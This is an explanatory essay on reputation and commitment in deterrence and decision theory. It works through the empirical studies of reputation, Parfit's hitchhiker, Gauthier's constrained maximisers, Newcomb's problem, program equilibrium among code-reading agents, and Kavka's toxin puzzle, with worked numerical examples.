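Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to make that worthwhile. He studied European politics in the 1930s and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and did not find in either case that leaders predicted what an opponent would do from its record of backing down. Ted Hopf likewise found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United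 States did in less important regions.

These findings are serious because they come from what leaders said while making decisions. If leaders reasoned as Schelling supposed, some of them should have mentioned it. A sceptic writing in War on the Rocks adds that the record of American threats does not support the claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another, but the writer accepts that a state's past behaviour probably has some influence on its opponents.

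Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied in a 2015 article that the critics had missed evidence of reputation by treating judgments about a state's interests as separate from it. In most models of reputation, other players infer what an agent wants from what it has done. If a state gives up a colony without a fight, others may conclude that it doesn't care much about colonies. A leader might later say only that this state has little interest in its colonies, and a historian would count that as a judgment about interests, although it came from past behaviour.

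They also argue that leaders use this information mainly before a crisis, when they decide whether to start one. During the crisis, they pay more attention to new information, such as troop movements. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister believed that Britain would not use force, because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. That reasoning would not appear in a study of the period after the invasion. Britain did fight, so the example also shows that a reputation can affect an opponent's choice and still mislead him.

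### Counting later challenges

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether past retreats invite challenges, using a list of 2,332 military threats, displays of force and clashes between states from 1816 to 2001. They counted a state's reputation as bad if the state had yielded in a dispute without using force, and as good if it had fought and won. They left out stalemates and compromises because observers could interpret those either way. They treated each reputation as strongest in the year after the dispute and fading to nothing over ten years.

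A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Some states get into more disputes of every kind, which gives them more chances both to yield and to be challenged. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for this, a state that had yielded the previous year was still more than twice as likely to face a challenge. The pattern also held when they compared each pair of states only with itself at other times.

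Much of the increased risk of a challenge after a concession might come from the same opponent asking for more. Excluding the state that had won the earlier concession reduced the increase from over 100 per cent to about 60 per cent, so other states seem to notice a retreat too but respond less. A state that had not won a war in the past ten years was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won a war the year before.

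A state that had yielded over territory in the previous year was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on that risk. This is closer to Downs and Jones's view that a state has several reputations than to Schelling's view that any retreat weakens its credibility in all disputes. A change of leader made no clear difference, which suggests that the reputation belongs mostly to the state.

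These results don't prove that the retreat causes the later challenges. A state may yield because it is weaker or more distracted than the statistics show, and others may challenge it for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military capabilities, alliances and several other factors, but they couldn't control for everything a rival government can see. Even so, the effect appears in many versions of the test, which would be surprising if past behaviour were irrelevant.

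A real effect can still be too small to justify a war. Suppose a state would normally face a challenge from a previously uninvolved state in 5 per cent of years. If yielding raises this to 8 per cent in the next year, and the effect then fades steadily over ten years, yielding leads to an average of about one-sixth of an extra challenge in total. Fighting to protect its reputation with these states is then worthwhile only if fighting does the state less than about one-sixth of the harm that another challenge would do. This threshold would be higher for a state that expected many challenges over similar territory.

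### When fighting uses up the army

Treisman (2004) pointed out in *Rational Appeasement* that expecting more challengers can be a reason to give way, and not only a reason to fight, as it has been so far. An army that fights today may not be fit to fight tomorrow, whereas the store in the chain-store model loses money on each fight but is just as able to fight the next one.

Suppose an empire has two provinces, each of which owes it a tribute of 3. The provinces decide in turn whether to refuse. If one refuses, the empire can fight or let it keep the money. Fighting costs each side 2, and only a strong empire collects the tribute by fighting. The provinces initially think there is a 70 per cent chance that the empire is strong.

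If the army fully recovers after each war, reputation works as it does for the chain store. Suppose the first province refuses and either type of empire would fight it. The second province learns nothing from the fight, so it still thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the empire is strong. If it refuses too, a strong empire will fight and a weak one will give in, so the province expects to lose 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. It pays the 3 instead. A weak empire is therefore willing to lose 2 in the first war to get 3 from the second province.

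Now suppose the first war halves what a strong empire can collect in the second war. It would spend 2 to collect 1.5, so even a strong empire would let the second province go. The second province knows this and refuses. If the empire had conceded to the first province, its army would still be fresh, and the second province would again face an expected loss of 3.5 if it refused.

The table shows the empire's total payoff if the first province refuses. It assumes that the second province takes a concession as a sign of weakness when the army recovers, but not when the first war weakens the army.

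| Response to the first province | Strong, army recovers | Weak, army recovers | Strong, army weakened | Weak, army weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Concede | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If there were only one province, a strong empire would fight it and gain 1. It concedes in the last two columns because it expects a second challenge. Walter predicted the opposite, although the empire is thinking about the future just as carefully.

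The result depends on the assumption that the second province learns nothing from a concession. This is reasonable here, because a strong empire has as much reason to concede as a weak one. But if the second province took a concession as a sign of weakness anyway, it would refuse too, and a strong empire would get 1 whether it had fought or conceded.

Treisman found that if the first war reduces what a strong empire can later collect by a factor of *a*, fighting the first province can't deter the second when the stake is less than *a* times the cost of fighting. In our example, the stake is 3 and this limit is 2 × 2 = 4, so fighting the first province wouldn't deter the second. He also found that conceding to the first challenger can become more important when the second may be more aggressive, because even a strong government will need its forces later.

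Treisman illustrates the model with Britain, which gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, and later over a Central American canal and Alaska's border. Britain had 300,000 troops in South Africa at the height of the Boer War and regarded France and Russia as more dangerous rivals. When British and French forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, after the Venezuelan dispute, Britain mobilised its navy and France backed down. If every retreat showed weakness, Britain's retreat over Venezuela should have made France bolder.

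Spain under Philip IV did the opposite. His ministers thought losing any possession would lead to the loss of the rest, so they fought almost everywhere. When Spain intervened in Italy in the late 1620s, it had to cut spending on its forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins over five years to 29 million over the next five. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and part of Brazil in 1630. Catalonia and Portugal rebelled in 1640, partly because of the taxes that paid for these wars.

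These two cases show why a readiness to fight does not always deter challengers, but Treisman does not present them as a test of his model. They would be a weak test, since Spain also suffered from plague and economic depression. The model also suggests that abandoning a very expensive war does less damage than leaders often fear. If almost any government would have abandoned such an expensive war in Vietnam, observers learned little about how resolute the United States was from its decision to leave.

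### Separating the future from stakes and power

Treisman's argument makes it harder to interpret the number of ethnic groups in Walter's study. More possible challengers make a reputation more valuable, but they also make it more valuable to keep the army from being exhausted. If both effects are real, they may cancel out, and governments with many minorities may concede no less than others even though all of them think about later challengers. The absence of an average effect shows that the number of minorities poorly predicts whether a government will fight, but not that governments ignore the future.

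Power and stakes also vary within a single country. India treated separatists in Kashmir more harshly than those in Assam in the 1980s and 1990s, and it used more violence in Punjab after 1987 than before. The number of ethnic groups cannot explain these differences, because it did not change. Butt (2017), in *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, argues that governments respond to how secession would affect their security against other states. A new state can quickly change the balance of power in a region, and the government may not be able to rely on the new state's promises.

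Butt's explanation is also about the future, but not about reputation. A government might fight because it fears what this province would do after independence, even if no other province were watching. Its leaders might still publicly claim to be deterring other provinces, so researchers could not tell from their speeches which reason mattered more.

The best evidence would come from following one government as the number of challengers it expected changed while the value of the disputed land stayed the same. The existing studies can't do this because their count of ethnic groups does not change over time. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo can compare the same states before and after a retreat, but they measure how others respond to a reputation, not why the government chose to retreat or fight. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a retreat invites similar challenges, but much weaker evidence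 that governments fight harder when they expect more challenges.

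## What reason remains when the situation will never recur?

Every government in these studies could expect to deal with other challengers later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a bargain between two people who expect no later dealings. A traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he manages to stop the only other driver. He has no money on him, but he promises her a large reward once she has taken him home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so they both know he won't do it, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

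Decision theorists call this case *Parfit's hitchhiker*. We assume that the driver and the traveller never meet again and that nobody else hears what happened. Reputation then gives a rescued traveller no reason to pay. Yet only travellers who would pay get out of the desert.

Parfit argued that the traveller cannot simply decide to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can make the decision, he must already believe that he sometimes acts against his own interest. So he needs a lasting disposition to pay, and not just a policy that he would abandon once he got home. Parfit mentions that people can change their motives by forming habits, changing jobs or having children. These changes take too long to make at the roadside, so the traveller would have to start before his journey. Parfit thought that, under the self-interest theory, it is rational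 for the traveller to change his motives if he can, but still irrational for him to pay. Other philosophers dispute that paying is irrational.

Some dispositions directly benefit the people who have them, even if nobody else knows about them. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she could only be sure of stopping in time if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. The traveller's honesty, by contrast, is useful to him only if the driver can detect it.

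### How well must the driver judge?

Let V be what the rescue is worth to the traveller and f the fare he has promised. The driver takes him home only if she thinks he will pay, and she judges this correctly with probability a. A payer expects a × (V − f), because he gets home only if she judges him correctly, and then he pays. A non-payer expects (1 − a) × V, because he gets home only if she is wrong. It is better to be a payer if

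a > V/(2V − f).

If V is 10 and f is 5, she must be right more than about 67 per cent of the time for payers to do better than non-payers. At 80 per cent accuracy, a payer expects 4 and a non-payer 2, but at 60 per cent the payer expects 3 and the non-payer 4. The threshold falls to about 53 per cent if the fare is 1 and rises to about 91 per cent if it is 9.

The formula assumes that the driver is equally good at recognising both kinds of traveller. If she is soft-hearted, and takes home 90 per cent of payers and 50 per cent of non-payers, a payer expects 4.5 and a non-payer 5. With this fare, honest travellers do better only if they get a lift more than twice as often as dishonest ones, so a driver who helps nearly everyone gives travellers little reason to be honest.

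If the detour costs the driver 2 and the fare is 5, she needs at least a 40 per cent chance of being paid. Suppose she judges travellers correctly 80 per cent of the time. If half of all travellers are payers, 80 per cent of those who seem honest to her will pay, so she takes them. If only one in ten is a payer, the figure falls to 31 per cent, and she drives past everyone. An honest traveller then gains nothing from his honesty, because too many cheats look like him.

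The retiring owner's threat to sue her last client works in a similar way. Suppose the client has probability a of judging correctly whether she would sue, and pays his $2,000 only if he thinks she would. If she would sue, she gets $2,000 when he judges correctly and loses $1,000 when he doesn't. If she wouldn't, she gets $2,000 only when he is wrong. Being the kind of owner who sues is better if a is above 0.6. If the client never makes a mistake, she never has to carry out her threat, whereas the honest traveller with a perfect driver always has to keep the promise to pay.

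### Constrained maximisers

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between strangers, each has to judge the other. The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on this in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises Gauthier's main argument, which is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because this brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with them. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a *constrained maximiser*. Constrained maximisers cooperate with those they take to be like themselves and betray everyone else, while *straightforward maximisers* always betray.

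Suppose an agent gets 1 for betraying a cooperative partner, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual betrayal and 0 for cooperating with a partner who betrays him. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p; otherwise they betray each other. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he mistakenly cooperates and is betrayed with probability q.

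Both types get 1/3 from mutual betrayal, so we need only compare what they gain or lose relative to that. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 when he and a similar partner recognise each other, which adds rp/3 on average. He loses 1/3 when somebody fools him, which subtracts (1 − r)q/3. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when he fools somebody, which adds 2rq/3. The constrained maximiser does better if

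rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, or p/q > (r + 1)/r.

The table shows how many times larger p must be than q.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Lowest ratio of p to q |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 3 in 4 | 2.3 |
| Nearly everyone | 2 |

If half the population are constrained maximisers and they recognise each other 60 per cent of the time, they do better than cheats only if cheats fool them less than 20 per cent of the time. The required ratio of recognising each other to being fooled never falls below 2, because a cheat finds more victims when more people are willing to cooperate. It is very high when constrained maximisers are rare, so the first few to appear among cheats will do badly unless they are almost impossible to fool.

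Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extended Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, as when one constrained maximiser recognises another who fails to recognise him. The extension makes little difference with the payoffs above. If each recognises the other independently, we find that the condition keeps the same form, but p becomes the chance that one recognises the other, rather than the chance that they recognise each other. A constrained maximiser is as likely to gain from such an accident as to lose.

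Franssen's objection is more serious. He suggests that the argument may apply only to one rational person who enters a population of rule-followers. The formula treats r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.15, constrained maximisers do better when they make up more than a third of the population and worse when they make up less. A population can therefore last whether everyone in it is constrained or nobody is. Like the folk theorem, the argument shows that cooperation is possible, but not that rational people will reach it.

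Gauthier's argument requires only that people be partly readable, or "translucent". Nobody claims that humans are fully transparent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, but we often predict each other successfully, and firms or countries that have to deliberate in public may be easier to read than individuals.

Capraro and Halpern (2016) used a similar idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. A player may believe that if he switches to betrayal, his partner might sense his guilt and change her own choice. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), suppose she senses a planned betrayal with probability s and betrays in response, but otherwise cooperates. He expects 5(1 − s) + s from betraying and gets 3 from cooperating, so he should cooperate if s is at least 0.5. The grim trigger requires the same minimum discount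 factor in a repeated game, because both thresholds equal (T − R)/(T − P), with s here taking the place of the discount factor.

### Newcomb's problem

The driver's judgement depends on what the traveller will do later, but the traveller's payment can't cause the judgement, because it comes afterwards. Philosophers have argued about this kind of connection since Robert Nozick published *Newcomb's problem* in 1969. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take both or only the opaque one. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that one, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both.

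*Evidential decision theory* values an act by how good it would be to learn that one will perform it, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. If the predictor is 75 per cent accurate, taking one box has an expected value of 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

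*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by its effects. Her choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and whatever that is, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. So she should take both, even if the predictor has never been wrong.

The two theories differ here because she doesn't know what is in the opaque box. The rescued traveller is already certain that the driver took him home, so his payment can't be evidence of the rescue, and it can't cause it either. Under both theories, he should therefore keep his money. Under both, he should also have become a payer before his journey, if he could and if the driver was likely to notice.

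To recommend the payment itself, we need *updateless choice*, which means following the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in. If the driver is accurate enough, that policy is to pay. Cooper and colleagues ask a related question about what an agent would have wanted to commit herself to at some earlier time. They note that for a causal decision theorist, the answer depends on how much earlier. If the predictor based his prediction on her DNA at birth, no later commitment can affect it, so she would still plan to take both boxes.

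### When similar agents choose alike

In the cases so far, somebody forms a belief about the agent and acts on it. Two people may also have a reason to cooperate because they think alike, even if they know nothing else about each other. Suppose your partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma is an exact copy of you, in another room. You will presumably both do the same thing, so you will get 3 each if you cooperate or 1 each if you defect. On that reasoning, you should cooperate.

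An evidential decision theorist accepts this argument, even if the copy isn't exact. If two players make the same choice with probability x, cooperating is worth 3x and betraying is worth 5(1 − x) + x, so cooperating is better when x is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At x = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and betraying is worth 1.4. A causal decision theorist rejects the argument because your choice doesn't affect your copy's, and whatever your copy does, you do better by betraying.

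The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that this closely resembles Newcomb's problem. Suppose each player can either cooperate, which puts a million dollars in the other's box, or take a thousand dollars for himself. If the players are alike, each is in effect both the chooser and the other's predictor.

Real twins are more likely than strangers to cooperate with each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nothing suggests they do so because of this argument. They may just like each other. People also have trouble knowing how similar their reasoning is. Two players with the same upbringing may still disagree about the argument itself, and a causal reasoner may then betray an evidential reasoner who cooperates.

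### Programs that read each other

Computer programs are much easier to compare than people. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Oesterheld describes games in which two players each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

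Suppose two players each submit a program, which can either give its own player 1 or give the other player 3. In an ordinary one-shot game, both players would take the 1. But each could submit a program with the instruction "If the other program is identical to this one, give 3. Otherwise, take 1." Each player then gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change, even if they have never played before and never will again.

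This program is fragile. Both programs defect if one copy has an extra space, or if one person writes the equivalent "If the programs differ, take 1. Otherwise, give 3". Two people writing their programs separately would be unlikely to write identical ones.

More robust programs look at what the other program does rather than how its code is written. One kind cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate if it does. The proof is easy when the other program is a copy with different spacing. Another kind cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates. Two programs of this kind cooperate with each other and don't get stuck in a loop, even though each has to reason about the other's reasoning. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself.

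A third kind of program runs the other program and copies what it does. If both do this, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's solution is for the program to cooperate without running the other in a small, randomly chosen share of cases, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. If that share is 5 per cent, a program that always takes the 1 gets 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.15 on average, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

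The result can be unfair even when programs can read each other's code. Oesterheld mentions an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. By our calculation, they get 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because the other's program would punish any different program by always taking the 1, which would leave the first player with at most 1.

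Program equilibrium also avoids the traveller's main difficulty. A program can't switch to defecting after the other player has cooperated, because its code already fixes what it will do. The code is therefore a commitment as well as a readable disposition. Reading it would be pointless if a player could show one program and run another. Some players also don't want to be readable. Oesterheld notes that stock traders usually hide their programs, because one trader's gain is largely another's loss. Governments have something like readable code in their laws and constitutions, but they can break or reinterpret these when the time comes to follow them.

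### Simulations inside simulations

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, studied AI agents who can watch a simulation of their own game before they play it. Suppose a computer shows two agents what copies of themselves do in a Prisoner's Dilemma before the agents play it themselves. If the copies don't see a simulation, watching them doesn't help the agents cooperate. Agents who have seen a simulation know they are real and that their choice can no longer affect anyone else's, so they betray each other whatever the copies did.

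The result changes if the copies may also see a simulation, whose agents may see another, and so on. Each attempt to start another simulation has a 1 per cent chance of failing, so the chain always ends. The agents in the last simulation choose first, those one level up watch them and then choose, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' choices count towards the payoffs, and all the agents want the real ones to do well.

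An agent who has just watched ten nested games can't tell whether she is real or whether somebody above is watching her. If both agents follow the grim trigger, she gains by betraying only if she is real, which has a 1 per cent chance. If she isn't, the agents above see her betrayal and betray each other, and the real pair end up with 1 each instead of 3. With our usual payoffs, the expected payoff from betrayal is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so she cooperates.

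Kovarik and colleagues proved that this setting is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which the discount factor is the chance that the computer starts another simulation. Cooperation is again possible if that chance is at least 0.5. The folk theorem also applies, so there are undesirable equilibria too. For example, one agent could require the other to accept a betrayal whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten.

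So there is a kind of repetition here, even though no real agent plays more than once. Each agent protects her record because another agent may be about to see it, as the principle requires, and because she can't rule out being one of the copies.

### Deserving trust

The researcher Andrew Critch thinks people often face something like Newcomb's problem in ordinary life. His *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* considers a version in which both boxes are transparent, so you can see the million dollars before you choose. Taking the extra $1,000 as well is then very tempting, but a good predictor would not have offered the million to someone who gives in. You are in a similar position when a friend or employer gives you a great opportunity because she thinks you won't exploit it. She had some chance of predicting what you would do, and you can already see what she has given you.

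The other person needn't be a good judge of what you will do. Critch supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect 10 per cent of the time and guesses at random otherwise. Being someone who takes one box still adds $100,000 to your expected winnings from the box that may hold $1,000,000, far more than the $1,000 you forgo. Critch therefore says the reason to be loyal depends on how valuable the opportunity was and how well the other person understood you when she offered it.

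The result in this example depends largely on the uneven stakes. If the random guesses are coin tosses, the predictor is right 55 per cent of the time. In the hitchhiker's formula, that accuracy is enough only if the fare is less than about 18 per cent of what the rescue is worth. The argument gives people good reason to keep a promise, even to a poor judge of character, when the burden of keeping it is small compared with what it brought them. It doesn't support keeping a promise when the burden is half of what it brought, unless the other person was a fairly good judge.

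Critch also suggests why taking both boxes is a mistake. If the predictor works by imagining you in front of the boxes, you might be the imagined you, whose choice decides whether the real you gets the million. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if you think there is an even chance that you are in a simulation, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both.

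Critch argues that you can't safely base your decision on being conscious, even if a figure in somebody's imagination isn't. If you planned to take both boxes only when conscious, the predictor would have to imagine you as believing yourself conscious, or he would get your choice wrong.

This clever reply applies best to a predictor who reproduces your reasoning in detail. The driver in the desert has seen the traveller blush, but she hasn't imagined him at his front door reasoning about whether to pay, so he has little reason to suspect that he is part of her thoughts. Cooper and colleagues found that suitable beliefs about being a simulation can make causal decision theory compatible with the best advance policy in a wide range of cases, including many where nobody runs a literal copy. But they found exceptions where a slight change in the agent's chance of choosing an act makes the prediction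 jump. Even where the method works, it relies on beliefs that a person may not find credible, whereas an updateless traveller could pay without believing anything odd about where he is.

In *Deserving Trust, II*, Critch writes that his father kept every promise to him, and that at about 13 he decided to be like that too. He now asks himself whether people who can no longer observe or punish him would have trusted him if they had imagined what he is about to do. He insists that this is not about reputation. He wants the same from close colleagues, and is disappointed when they answer that they wouldn't want people to think badly of them.

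The distinction is sound, but it means the argument applies less widely than Critch's examples suggest. People usually decide whom to trust partly by reputation. If an employer relied only on your references, her trust is linked to your choice today only as far as those references reflected whatever now makes you loyal or disloyal. Someone who behaved well for years because others were watching could have earned the same references, and therefore the same trust.

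### Integrity and its limits

Critch refers his readers to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has made a broader case for integrity. Christiano chooses the act whose consequences he likes best, but he counts the consequences as if choosing an act caused everyone to have known all along that he is the kind of person who would choose it. Suppose a friend told him a secret that was worth 10 to him to learn, and he could gain 2 by passing it on. She wouldn't have told him if she had known he would pass it on, so he counts a loss of 10 against the gain of 2, even though she has already told him.

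People form expectations about Christiano from their experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he would do, and their impressions of his character. He argues that each of these gives him some reason to act with integrity. Instead of adding these reasons up, he uses a simpler method and imagines that his choice influences the past, though he doesn't think it really does. Several of the reasons come from ordinary effects on later dealings, so much of his case would convince someone who accepted only the principle about reputation.

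He also argues that a small chance of discovery protects a cheater less than it seems to. Suppose Alice has a 5 per cent chance of noticing that Bob has cheated her, rather than 50 per cent. She has to react ten times as strongly to deter him equally well, and she may take cheating so hard to detect as a better sign of his real character. Bob's expected loss could then be much the same in both cases. This would make consequence-free cheating rare, although it depends on whether people like Alice react so strongly.

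Christiano calls his rule an approximation, and some of his reasons for it apply only to someone who makes updateless choices. He doesn't apply it everywhere. If he and a friend were each trying to name the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't assume that choosing 17 would make her expect 17. He also wouldn't bomb Moscow in response to a Russian invasion of Latvia on the theory that being vindictive enough guarantees peace. He doesn't treat his word as sacred, and would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret.

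In a separate argument, Christiano considers a true one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two civilisations see each other once through a wormhole, and each sends one player. A player who cooperates accepts a 1 per cent risk of death to spare the other a 2 per cent risk. He gives three reasons why a player might cooperate anyway:

- *Kindness*, K, is how much she values the other's survival compared with her own.
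- *Correlation*, C, is how much likelier the other is to cooperate if she does, because they reason alike.
- *Reciprocity*, R, is how much likelier the other is to cooperate if she does, because he predicts her choice and responds to it.

Because she is kind, sparing him the 2 per cent is worth 2K to her. Correlation reduces her own risk by 2C, and reciprocity reduces it by 2R. She should therefore cooperate if 2K + 2C + 2R > 1, or K + C + R > 0.5. If K is 0.2, C is 0.05 and R is 0.1, she should betray him. If C were 0.3 instead, she should cooperate, provided that she accepts evidential or updateless reasoning. A causal decision theorist would ignore the correlation, and would count the prediction only if she might be a simulation used to make it.

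Christiano thinks that C is probably above zero but may be extremely small, because both players already know most of what makes them alike. He doesn't expect R to matter much on its own for civilisations like ours, which have no good technology for predicting people. R also requires the other player to reward predicted cooperation. The reasons can strengthen each other if the universe is large and contains many similar games, because a player's choice is then evidence about what very many others will do. If she cares about strangers everywhere, each extra cooperator is good news, because he accepts a 1 per cent risk and removes a 2 per cent risk for the other player. The size of the universe makes no difference if she cares only about herself. Christiano thinks the correlations are nearly impossible to estimate and says the whole picture may be wrong.

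### Which occasions does each reason need?

The reasons in this section depend on the future much less than reputation does, but some depend on it more than others. The example of the retiring owner shows these differences as her options run out.

| The owner's situation | Reputation | Adopting a readable disposition | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several clients are still to come | Can give a reason | Can give a reason | Can give a reason |
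| Only the last client is left, and he hasn't decided whether to pay | No reason | Can give a reason | Can give a reason |
| The last client has refused to pay | No reason | No reason | Can give a reason |

Reputation is useful only if another occasion follows the suit, but a disposition that others can read can be worth adopting for a single occasion that may never come. If the driver reads travellers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and V and f are 10 and 5 as before, being a payer is worth 4.5 to a stranded traveller and being a non-payer is worth 1. If he has a 1 in 100 chance of ever breaking down in the desert, being a payer is worth 0.035 more to him before he sets out. He should become one if he would lose less than that by doing so, including what he would lose on other occasions when nobody could have read him. Once he is home, he gains nothing by becoming one.

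Correlation doesn't fit neatly into this order because it requires another agent, not another occasion. It can give an evidential decision theorist a reason to cooperate in the only game she will ever play, provided she is unsure what the other player does. The owner's last client has already chosen, so the owner can't learn anything about his choice from her own.

Under updateless choice, the owner can still have reason to sue after the last client has refused, because the occasion need only have been possible once. The most extreme case is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which the agent pays because of a reward she would have received if a coin had landed the other way. But updateless choice doesn't require people to carry out every threat or keep every promise. If the driver couldn't tell honest travellers from dishonest ones, a policy of paying would never have benefited the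 traveller, and an updateless traveller who cared only about himself would keep his money.

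## Is it rational to carry out a disposition once its benefit is past?

When the retiring owner's last client refuses to pay, suing him costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. Her disposition to sue may have brought in thousands over the years, or she may have acquired it only for this client and it failed to make him pay. Philosophers disagree about whether suing could still be rational for her.

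Their examples are easy to misjudge because we have always lived among people who remember what we do. An example may seem to favour carrying out a commitment only because it doesn't rule out later benefits. We will therefore test each one by removing any later occasion, anyone who might find out, and any effect on the agent's lasting character, then asking whether carrying out the commitment still seems right.

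### The toxin

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) described an eccentric billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which would arrive hours before you were due to drink it. In this scenario, he can tell what you really intend.

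At midnight you know that you will have no reason to drink the toxin the next afternoon. Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention to drink it, so you can't win the money.

David Gauthier thought that you could win the million dollars by intending to drink the toxin, and that you should then drink it. Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that Gauthier moved the discussion from which act is best to which type of agent it is best to be. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) starts from the aim that your life go as well as possible. If you always choose whatever has the best consequences from then on, you can't sincerely intend to drink, so you lose the million. If you are willing to honour a commitment that leaves you better off than making none, you get the million and a day's illness. Gauthier concludes that this second way of deliberating is the rational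 one, and that the acts it selects are rational too.

He supports this by imagining another way to earn the money. Suppose you could prove your intention to the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin. You would probably put up with that for a million dollars. Then it must be better simply to decide to drink, which earns the same money without the night on the couch.

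Gauthier says he would think it mad not to be "the sort of person who would drink the toxin". That sounds most convincing if you expect more such offers, but his argument doesn't depend on them. Even with a single offer, it is better to be that sort of person at midnight. Suppose, though, that it is the afternoon, no such offer will come again, nobody will know what you do, and pouring the toxin away won't make you any less resolute about anything else. These conditions leave Gauthier's argument intact but remove much of its intuitive appeal, since we suspect that few people would still feel they ought to drink.

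Gauthier's example of two farmers seems more convincing. A farmer's neighbour will help with his harvest next week only if she expects him to help with hers the week after. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where nobody will know him, and he has no particular feeling for her. Once she has helped him, many people will still think he should help her, but perhaps only because he owes it to her after she spent days working in his fields. Gauthier sets morality aside and claims that helping her is rational. In the toxin case, you don't owe it to anyone to drink the toxin, and the intuition that you should drink it is much weaker.

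### Can it be rational to become irrational?

Parfit accepts that we should acquire useful dispositions, but he denies that this makes it rational to act on them. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he discusses a case he credits to Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats won't work on him. While drugged, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

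Gauthier replied that these acts are useful, because they convince the robber. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The mad acts now achieve nothing, but they still come from a disposition that is worth having, and on Gauthier's view they would be rational. This example passes our test easily, because the disposition lasts only until the robber leaves and the story doesn't depend on another robbery.

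The case of the drugged man is a less complete refutation than it looks, because he isn't carrying out a decision, whereas Gauthier's later theory concerns people who deliberate and then honour what they decided. Finkelstein, who is sympathetic to Gauthier, makes a similar distinction in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999). It might be rational for a person to take a pill that would make her act in her own interests, but that wouldn't show that her actions under its influence were rational.

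Parfit has an answer to the couch argument that doesn't depend on drugs. The million is a reward for intending to drink the toxin, so drinking it does nothing to help the plan succeed and is just an unwelcome side effect of the intention. You can agree that it is best to be someone who will drink and still think that drinking is irrational when the time comes.

He also attacks the idea that a theory of rationality is correct if believing it would make our lives go better. A demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People would benefit from believing this, but it wouldn't be true. Gauthier had first argued that the ordinary self-interest theory implies we should replace it with his. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is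 false, what it implies we should believe is no support for anything. Gauthier later dropped that argument and argued for his theory directly.

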